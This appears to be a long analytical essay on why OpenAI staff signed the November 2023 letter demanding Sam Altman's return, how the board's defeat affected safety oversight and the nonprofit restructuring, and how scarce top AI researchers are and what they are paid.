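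Executives were involved with the letter from the start. Altman discussed with Murati when to send it, and she called it "our petition" in a text to Microsoft's Kevin Scott, according to Field. Its wording also suggests their involvement. The full text, reprinted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, mentions the leadership or "leadership team" four times. It also describes negotiations with the directors that most signers had not attended, so ordinary engineers who signed were vouching for events they knew about only from their managers.

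The letter then spread quickly. Its final version mentions Microsoft's new subsidiary, so it was finished after Nadella announced the subsidiary at around midnight on Sunday, San Francisco time. By the time Shontell's article appeared at 8:39 the next morning, more than 500 people had signed, or about one a minute through the night. Employees posted running totals on Twitter during the day. The Decoder (2023) relayed two of them, about 650 and then 730, and the count later reached 747, according to The Irish Times. Brockman later said that so many people were signing that they temporarily crashed Google Docs (Business Insider, *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*).

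At that speed, few signers could have looked into the dispute themselves. They had the board's short announcements, what their colleagues and managers told them, and a growing list of names with Murati's at the top.

### Murati's two roles

Murati had been complaining about Altman's management for at least a year. Field describes a document from September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was causing chaos. She also objected that he pushed staff to change priorities and told other people his concerns about her work. In 2023 she gave Sutskever most of the screenshots in his memo and answered directors' questions about Altman.

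The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that the directors had counted on Murati to calm the employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive. They also felt unable to reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence. So once she changed sides and became the letter's first signer, they could not answer her without exposing her as their source.

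Murati disputes part of this story. When the New York Times reported on her role in 2024, her lawyer called it "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision. She told OpenAI's staff that individual directors had come to her, and that she had given them only "feedback Sam already knew". The 2022 document is consistent with her account, since an executive can complain to her boss in writing without trying to remove him.

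Toner remembers the conversations differently. In the 2024 podcast interview, she said two executives had told the directors that Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI and that they did not believe he would change. She did not name them, but several reports identified them as Murati and Sutskever. If those reports are right, Toner and Murati cannot both be giving a full account.

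On either account, Murati could have signed sincerely. She may have thought Altman was a bad manager and still preferred him to the collapse of the company, as Sutskever did. But her colleagues did not know about her complaints. When they saw her name at the top of the list, they could reasonably conclude that the board's first choice for interim chief executive had heard its case and found no merit in it.

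### The $86 billion share sale

OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell theirs only through a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors. Thrive Capital's offer, at the $86 billion valuation, was still open in November 2023, and Shontell reported that it was due to end in early December. Thrive put the deal on hold within hours of Altman's dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned.

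The sums were large for ordinary staff as well as for founders. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports base salaries starting at about $300,000 and an equity package of $2 million over four years, with some employees getting much more. The equity came to $500,000 a year, well above the starting base salary. SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that the directors had "destroyed the chance of generational wealth" for many of the team and that employees' equity was now worthless.

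Hagey told the podcast network TWiT that employees "were looking at millions of dollars each". They expected their equity to be worthless if Altman left, because he had built the relationships with investors. In an anonymous interview quoted by DailyAI, one employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake.

Altman has argued that the letter shows employees were not acting to protect their equity. At Davos in January 2024, he said that resigning would have "torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth, and that it was "quite unusual" for people to do that (quoted in Fortune, 2024). But the employees only threatened to resign, and the threat was a way to save the equity they would have lost by carrying it out.

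Suppose an employee thinks her equity would keep a fraction *f* of its value under another chief executive, and that threatening to resign has a probability *s* of bringing Altman back. Suppose also that if the threat fails, everyone leaves and the equity is lost. In purely financial terms, the staff should make the threat when *s* is greater than *f*. If they expect to keep 70% of the value without Altman, they need a better than 70% chance of success. If they expect to keep 10%, they need only a better than 10% chance, and if they expect the equity to be worthless, almost any chance is enough. Any compensation from Microsoft lowers the chance they need.

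Money therefore explains why the staff as a group wanted Altman back better than it explains why any particular person signed. The sale would go ahead or fail for all the employees together, and one more name on a list of 600 hardly changed the odds. An employee who cared only about the money could have declined to sign and collected the same amount. To explain why almost everyone signed, we need motives that apply to the act of signing itself.

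### Loyalty and the mission

Many employees did act as if they felt strongly. Brockman recalled staff "streaming out of the office" after the dismissal, canceling their Thanksgiving plans and packing into backyards around the Bay Area to give speeches about what to do next. Before the letter became public, hundreds had posted hearts online in support of Altman's reinstatement, and many also posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

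That slogan is about colleagues and does not mention Altman. Brockman's later account also emphasizes the group. According to Summify's summary of a 2026 interview, he and Altman had begun planning a new company with close collaborators, and the employees wanted to stay together even while competitors were trying to hire them. Employees could want this without thinking much about the chief executive. One employee interviewed in December 2023 dismissed the idea that Altman was an exceptional leader, and Sohail reports that employees had no cult-like attachment to him.

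The reaction surprised people on both sides. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and Brockman called their support a "real honest surprise". Both had helped found the company and had worked there for eight years, so at least one of them should have noticed if the staff had been devoted to Altman all along. It seems more likely that much of the feeling arose that weekend, when employees realized that their company might disappear. Brockman's surprise may be partly modesty, though, and Sutskever, as chief scientist, may not have been a good judge of staff opinion.

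Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, as summarized on Pedro Doria's wiki, says the crisis revealed a weakness in OpenAI's culture, which was supposedly built around a higher mission but had come to rely on Altman. Hagey's point about investors is similar, but she describes the dependence as financial. If Altman was the one who could raise money, an employee could want him back out of loyalty, for her shares or for the company's research, and nobody could tell which from her signature.

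The signers also described their demand as a defense of the mission. They wrote that OpenAI's work on safety and governance "shapes global norms" and that the board had endangered it. Some of them surely believed this. A safety researcher, for example, might have thought her work was useful only where people were building the most capable models. If most of her colleagues were about to leave for Microsoft, staying at a nonprofit with no research staff would have done little for the mission. She could have signed for that reason even if she suspected the directors were right about Altman. But she could not weigh the board's complaints about safety reviews, because the directors had not told the staff about them.

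### A board that gave no reasons

The plainest complaint in the letter is about the directors' silence. The signers wrote that, despite many requests for specific facts, the board had "never provided any written evidence". Even employees who did not admire Altman could be angry about this. They had seen directors they barely knew remove the head of a successful company overnight, replace his successor within three days and refuse to explain either decision. They might well have wondered how such directors would treat them.

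Toner thinks the staff were also misled about their options. In the podcast interview, she said that people inside the company heard from early on that either Altman would come back immediately, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, which is generally skeptical of her, replies that the threat of destruction was real mainly because so many employees had threatened to quit. That is fair, but it partly supports Toner. If people signed because they believed the company would collapse without Altman, their signatures helped make that belief true. The directors could have interrupted this by offering a third option early, such as Altman's provisional return during an investigation, and explaining it to the whole staff. They agreed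 to something similar on Tuesday, after almost everyone had signed.

### Fear and peer pressure

Toner's most serious claim is that some people signed out of fear. She said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics. She added that those with "terrible experiences" found it very hard to object when colleagues started asking for his return, because he could "make their lives miserable" if he came back.

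The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Sutskever's memo to the board had a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", but he admitted under questioning that he had not discussed it with a colleague who, according to the memo, was at the relevant meetings. Toner gave no names or examples of retaliation in the part of the interview where she made the claim, and she had an obvious reason to look for explanations of the letter other than support for Altman.

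The skeptical evaluation accepts that self-interest, sentiment and fear must explain part of the response, and it treats the employees' support as only "modest evidence" that the board was wrong. It gives little weight to general reports of fear, arguing that a journalist could find five people at almost any big company willing to say anonymously that their boss frightens them. It gives more weight to named testimony, citing Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote publicly that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him and treated others worse. But Irving's statement is about Altman's character and doesn't explain why anyone signed in November 2023.

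Ordinary peer pressure is a better-supported explanation. Colleagues called and messaged some of the people who hesitated and implored them to sign. Sohail, drawing on the December interviews, reports that some employees felt pressured. This kind of pressure does not require threats. The list was open, so colleagues could see who had not signed, and by Monday night only about 23 names were missing.

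Signing also carried little risk by then. The letter did not commit anyone to leave, and the board could hardly have punished more than 700 people if it had won. If Altman won, the few employees who had not asked for his return would stand out. An employee with no opinion about the dismissal was therefore safer signing, even if Altman had never retaliated against anyone.

The first few signers publicly opposed the people who legally controlled the company, without knowing how many others would join. So fear of Altman or of standing out can explain the last hundred signatures much more easily than the first hundred.

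### How a petition gathers force

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this process in 1978, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He supposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would think that one was full of radicals and the other contained a single troublemaker.

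The same reasoning applies to an open letter at a company of 770 people. The thresholds below are invented, and chosen so that the total is the 747 signatures reported for the Monday.

| Group | People | Names each needs to see before signing | Total after they sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Committed supporters of the letter | 40 | 0 | 52 |
| Close colleagues of the first signers | 108 | 50 | 160 |
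| Staff who want company before they act | 240 | 150 | 400 |
| Staff who join a clear majority | 250 | 350 | 650 |
| Staff who sign so as not to stand out | 97 | 600 | 747 |
| Staff who never sign | 23 | none is enough | 747 |

The 52 executives and committed supporters sign first, and they would do so even if no one else did. That is just enough names for the close colleagues to sign, which brings the total to 160. Each later group then finds the list long enough to sign too, and the total reaches 747.

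If the 12 executives don't sign, the list stops at 40. The close colleagues are waiting for 50 names, so they never sign, and neither does anyone else. The other 758 employees hold the same opinions in both cases, but a reporter would describe the first company as united behind its former chief executive and the second as having a small group of malcontents.

The result also depends on what the board does. Suppose the directors publish a convincing explanation, and 11 of the 108 close colleagues decide to wait until they see 200 names. The list then stops at 149, one short of what the next group needs. Real thresholds would be spread more evenly, so the real letter was probably less fragile. Its organizers could also phone people when signing slowed, which in effect lowers their thresholds.

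The model treats all signatures as equal, but they were not. Fortune noted that Sutskever's name came soon after Murati's. His signature was probably the most informative one for a researcher who had assumed that the board had good reasons, because he had voted for the dismissal and knew those reasons. Such a researcher could easily have taken his signature to mean that the complaints were false. But Sutskever had changed sides to save the company, and Murati still stands by her criticisms. The two signatures most likely to persuade doubters may therefore have suggested an opinion of Altman that neither signer held.

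The way the signing worked supports a cascade, because employees could see the names, colleagues announced the totals, and the executives' names were at the top. The running totals also fit a cascade. Signatures came in fast overnight, passed 84% of the staff at about 650, and slowed as few people remained. But the totals would look much the same if 747 people had decided independently and signed when they woke up and saw the document.

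### Telling the motives apart

Sutskever, and probably Murati, wanted Altman back despite believing serious accusations against him. For the rest of the staff, the evidence is mostly a few anonymous interviews and the recollections of people who won or lost that week. It shows that money mattered to some employees and that others felt pressured, but not how many were in each group.

Comparing signers with non-signers would reveal little about why people signed, because only about 23 employees were missing from the list and some of them may have been on leave. The signers' motives can't be inferred from the letter's demands either, because an employee who wanted to sell her shares, one who loved her team and one who thought the board was wrecking the mission would all have asked for Altman's return.

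We would know more about why employees signed if a few things had gone differently that weekend. If Thrive had promised to buy the shares whoever ran OpenAI, the employees who still signed would have had reasons other than the sale. An anonymous vote would have shown how many people signed because others could see their names. The directors had the least to lose from such a vote, since nearly the whole company had already signed the letter, but they would have had to tell employees what the vote was about.

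## What did the board's defeat do to safety oversight at OpenAI?

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had closed both of its teams for long-term AI safety and announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The November 2023 letter led to Toner, McCauley and Sutskever losing their board seats, but its connection to these later changes is weaker, because OpenAI was already becoming more commercial and needed far more money than a charity could raise.

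### The new directors

Rosie Campbell worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and signed the letter. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she testified at the Musk trial that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Taylor was a software executive and Summers was an economist. In March 2024 the board elected three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

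These appointments fit Nadella's view of what had gone wrong. He wanted a board mature enough to "make sure OpenAI doesn't blow up", as Luciano-Adams quoted him. The board lacked safety expertise at first, but Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, later joined and now chairs its safety committee.

The defeat may have a more lasting effect by making directors less willing to challenge the chief executive. Anyone who joins OpenAI's board now knows that four directors used their strongest power, firing the chief executive, and that three of them left the board within a week.

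### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors had kept Altman off the board and secured an independent investigation. Both concessions ended in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the investigation's results and gave Altman his seat back.

Lawyers from WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that the 2023 board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and the lawyers did not call the decision unreasonable. They also concluded that the board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately gave its reasons for firing him. They criticized the directors for rushing, warning none of the main stakeholders, and giving Altman no chance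 to answer.

Altman's defenders rely most on another of the lawyers' findings, that the board's decision to fire him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The lawyers also ruled out the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust. Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI never explained what caused the loss of trust.

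Four of the six incidents McCauley confirmed under oath concerned safety reviews or safety expertise, which seems to contradict the lawyers' account. The two accounts are compatible if the directors were objecting to what Altman had told them about safety reviews, rather than to the danger of any particular model. The lawyers did not include statements to the board among the things they ruled out.

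At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer testified that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Part-time directors can't inspect models themselves, so they depend on the chief executive's reports. On this view, the dismissal was partly a dispute about whether the board could oversee safety at all, rather than about whether a product was safe.

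Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the incidents, because OpenAI released only the summary. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that there was no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, which someone involved disputed. The review was also less independent than it could have been. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and they concluded by recommending that the board endorse that deal. Still, some of the findings can't have pleased Altman, which is some evidence that the review wasn't a whitewash.

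The board made some useful changes at the same time. It tightened the conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on the mission.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

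For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to that share. It had to compete for computing power in the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

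The promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, which is 5 a year. If OpenAI doubled its capacity within a year, 5 units would be 2.5% of what it had. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told which meaning applied, and that OpenAI could have left most of the 20% for the fourth year. In that case, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months.

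Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned immediately afterwards (Fortune, 2024). That Friday, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to Goldman (2024). Its roughly 25 remaining members moved to other research groups. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and proposed more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Fortune (2024) listed at least eight more researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

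The letter's role in this is unclear. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get computing power after the November crisis, but a sixth said the problem had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs and others because OpenAI's exit agreements put their vested equity at risk. Both accounts could be partly true if the team was short of computing power from the start and the shortage worsened after November.

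The board's defeat affected safety oversight most clearly through Sutskever. According to Kahn's sources, he never went back to work after Altman's return and had no part in directing the Superalignment team. They said he had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. He lost that influence because he had voted to dismiss Altman and the dismissal failed, largely because of the letter. But he would also have kept it if the directors had never dismissed Altman. So the failed dismissal as a whole probably hurt the team, and the letter was only one part of that.

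Later in 2024, OpenAI also closed Campbell's own team, AGI Readiness, which worked on preparing the world for very capable AI. About half of its members left instead of taking other jobs at the company, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on the trial. Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products over her years there. She had joined in 2021, so the trend she described may well have begun before the crisis.

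Within two weeks of OpenAI closing its Superalignment team, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. In announcing the committee, OpenAI also revealed that it was training its next frontier model (Fortune, 2024). The board defined the committee's powers that September in a document that OpenAI has not published.

### The plan to remove the nonprofit's control

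The 2023 directors lost their fight with the staff, but their successors still held the same legal power over the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that power. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would "run and control" OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

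On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court in Musk's case to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes a declaration by one of them, Todor Markov, who said he had come to see OpenAI's charter as a "smoke screen" that helped the company recruit and keep idealistic people but did not really check its growth.

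OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. Markov was among those working at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. But much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

The former employees could argue against the plan, but they could no longer threaten to stop work. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could stop the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had started her review in October 2024, six months before the former employees' brief. OpenAI dropped the original plan on 5 May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings credits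 the change to pressure from her and California's Rob Bonta. The brief came less than four weeks before OpenAI dropped the plan, but there is no good evidence that it caused the decision.

### What the nonprofit can still do

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the old structure, that plan and the outcome.

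| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
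| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The most important of these powers belongs to the Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, currently Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he attends its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The 2023 board had no such arrangement, and its members complained that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT before its release.

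The company also had to adopt OpenAI's charter as its principles. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise is close to Toner's idea that the mission could be worth more than the company. But OpenAI did not write the promise into the company's certificate of incorporation, so *Not For Private Gain* does not consider it legally binding.

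The main weakness is that the nonprofit's board, which supervises the company, has nearly the same members as the company's board. Taylor testified in May 2026 that all but one of the nonprofit's eight directors, Kolter, also sat on the company's board, Courthouse News reported. The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and remove directors would mean little if most of them felt loyal mainly to the company.

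Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If votes follow the published stakes, shareholders other than the nonprofit hold 74%, and about nine tenths of those votes would be enough to remove a director without the nonprofit's support. Microsoft, with 27%, could block such a removal. Shareholders can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, which is two on a board of seven, and only the nonprofit can appoint replacements. The power is modest, but investors had no vote in November 2023.

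The nonprofit's financial interests have changed too. It will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives directors a reason to release models sooner. OpenAI's mission-first rule also does not cover lobbying, where commercial and public interests can easily conflict.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values" on the business. The 2023 board had tried to do so but failed. At the trial, Taylor countered that the mission had not changed and that the new structure made it easier to raise the money the mission requires.

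The 2023 board had more legal power than the present one, but it was defeated because employees threatened to leave. Employees can still do this if directors make a decision they hate, and neither attorney general addressed that weakness. The power to halt a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman, because it leaves everyone's boss and colleagues in place. But a long delay could also cost employees money, and a committee that wanted to continue one would still need the staff to accept its reasons.

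### What the jury decided

The spring 2026 trial did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the 2025 restructuring because the restructuring happened after Musk sued. She had also made clear she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI.

Witnesses described the nonprofit's oversight as weak even before the letter. McCauley testified that the board increasingly doubted that it was really supervising the business, at a time when "the stakes" for safety were about to rise. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up a great deal when it shared its future profits with Microsoft in 2023, without properly valuing what it received. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. When the lawyer asked what part of its mission it lacked the money to pursue, Schizer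 said the nonprofit could have had more.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Because the jurors found that the suit was late, they never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, so the verdict is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI kept to its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

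### Did the reversal harm safety?

Critics of the letter can make a strong case that the staff removed the only body inside OpenAI able to put the mission above growth. The three outside directors had no financial interest in the company and no duty to its investors. They were willing to dismiss a popular and successful chief executive when they stopped trusting what he told them. Within fourteen months of their defeat, OpenAI had closed two safety teams and proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It is hard to imagine Toner or McCauley voting for that proposal, which two state governments had to stop.

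But the 2023 board was not overseeing safety well when the staff rebelled. It was deadlocked over adding a safety expert, it learned about important releases late, and it relied on a chief executive it did not believe. It had almost no options left besides dismissing him. The present committee is less independent, but it has better access to information and a power it can use without bringing down the company.

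Defenders of the signers cite WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal was not about product safety, and add that the directors handled it badly. Murati's complaints, by her own account, were not about safety either. The defenders' more important argument is about what would have happened if the directors had refused to give in. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. Her testimony is hard to dismiss as simple loyalty to Altman, because she still worried about the new directors and later left over the closure of her team.

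The restructuring gives her argument some support. Jennings and Bonta could demand a safety committee with the power to stop releases only because a charity controlled OpenAI's business. They could not have demanded this of a Microsoft subsidiary. But Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's license no longer excludes AGI, so part of what Campbell was trying to protect has since been lost.

Campbell's reason is harder to use in defense of the staff as a whole, because the work would have moved to Microsoft only if the staff carried out their threat to take it there. One researcher could not change what more than 700 colleagues would do, so signing was a reasonable response to that threat, but the signers together chose to make it. If most of them had stayed and worked under Shear, OpenAI would have kept its researchers, its charter and a board prepared to dismiss a chief executive.

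Reversing Altman's dismissal probably weakened safety oversight compared with what would have happened if the staff had accepted it, but by less than critics suggest, because OpenAI would have had the same need for money under any chief executive. The reversal probably left oversight stronger than a mass move to Microsoft would have. The directors share the blame for how narrow the employees' choice became. They never told employees that they were asking them to risk their jobs and savings for the sake of honest safety reporting.

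## How scarce are top AI researchers, and what has scarcity bought them?

OpenAI's employees won in November 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. Most people who have left a frontier lab since then went alone or with a few colleagues, often to a rival, and the big labs kept operating without them. But the researchers every lab wants have won extraordinary pay for themselves and considerable freedom to leave.

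### How many people can build a frontier model

The research workforce as a whole is fairly large. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. That averages about 2,100 per company, almost three times OpenAI's entire staff in November 2023. Zeki left out managers, executives and interns, and may have missed researchers with little public profile.

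Far fewer people could lead the training of a frontier model. Nolan describes "a relatively small group" with the necessary experience, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes the best researchers as "in extraordinarily short supply", but neither gives a number. People with this skill are hard to count partly because they learn it on very large training runs, which only a handful of companies can afford. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors, which is a rough guide to the size of a core team.

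A star researcher can get a lot for herself because several companies want her and each can supply the computing power she needs. Her employer can usually settle with her privately, and if it can't, it loses one person. A whole workforce can threaten the lab's existence, but only if hundreds of people agree on a demand and trust one another to act on it.

Star researchers make group departures more likely because colleagues follow them. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon joined him. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that more researchers than usual were starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

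### Who moves where

Anthropic has gained most from movement between the labs. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

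Zeki's more recent figures support the same conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that is growing faster will have a higher ratio even if its staff leave at the same rate. Anthropic's research headcount has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%.

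We can use the growth rates and hiring ratios to estimate how many researchers leave. Suppose each lab starts the year with 100 researchers. If Anthropic grows by 152 and hires 22 people for every departure, it loses about 7. If OpenAI grows by 97 and hires 5.7 for every departure, it loses about 21. The estimate is crude, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the hiring ratios cover only 2025. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could lose a fifth of its researchers in a year while almost doubling its research staff.

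Most of the people who leave DeepMind keep doing similar work. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, none of them a protest about safety. They cited large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Some also missed the open-ended science DeepMind did before Google reorganized it around its Gemini models, and others disliked tighter rules on publishing their research.

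### What the labs have paid

Meta started the most expensive recruiting contest in the summer of 2025, while staffing its new Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop relayed that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Altman said that June that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in leadership roles had received offers that large. Curi reports that the contest drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

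Google had already paid even more in a deal to bring back one researcher, Noam Shazeer. He helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but left in 2021 to found the start-up Character.AI after Google refused to release his chatbot. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire Shazeer and part of his team, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅 (*Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年*, 2026). Less than two years later he moved to OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture.

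These sums are less surprising given the labs' computing budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, a researcher who found a way to get the same results with 1% less computing would save the company $400 million a year. The same idea would have saved about $4 million in 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million in total, about one-ninetieth as much.

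Her value to the company also depends on how replaceable she is, meaning how much of her work others would do if she refused. If a colleague would have had the same idea three months later, she has saved the company $100 million rather than $400 million. If the idea leaks to rivals, it gives her employer no lasting advantage over them. A lab may still pay $100 million to keep her, particularly if she would otherwise have the idea at a competitor.

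OpenAI responded to Meta's offers by giving special bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers in August 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He also said his employees were staying anyway, and the 2025 hiring figures support that claim.

Amodei's policy may also affect how employees act together, although he did not defend it for that reason. If a company matches every outside offer, the few people who receive one can solve their problems privately, and their colleagues lose their strongest negotiators. Under a common pay scale, a top researcher who wants something changed has more reason to push for a change that covers everyone.

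### Equity that is easier to take away

Top researchers have also gained better share terms because they are scarce. New employees at a technology company typically earn their shares over four years, and often receive none until they have stayed for a minimum period. An employee who resigns eleven months into a four-year, $4 million grant gets nothing if there is a one-year minimum, but keeps about $917,000 if her shares vest monthly from the start. OpenAI ended its six-month minimum for new staff in December 2025, and Curi lists favorable vesting schedules among the perks of top researchers.

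Employees have also been able to sell more of their shares. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. The 2023 tender offer, which Altman's dismissal put at risk, valued it at $86 billion.

Equity can both strengthen and weaken employees' leverage. Those who have vested or sold more of their shares can better afford to resign over a principle. But those with large unvested grants in a fast-growing company lose more by leaving, unless their next employer makes up the loss. Rival labs usually do this for star researchers, but probably wouldn't for every engineer who signs a letter.

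Fortune noted that rival companies were using "strict noncompetes" as well as high pay to hold on to staff. Noncompetes are void in California, but courts in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, can enforce them if they are reasonable.

### Did the labs that lost people fall behind?

Several labs have lost many senior people at once or within months. None of these cases isolates the effect of the departures, because people also leave labs that are already doing badly.

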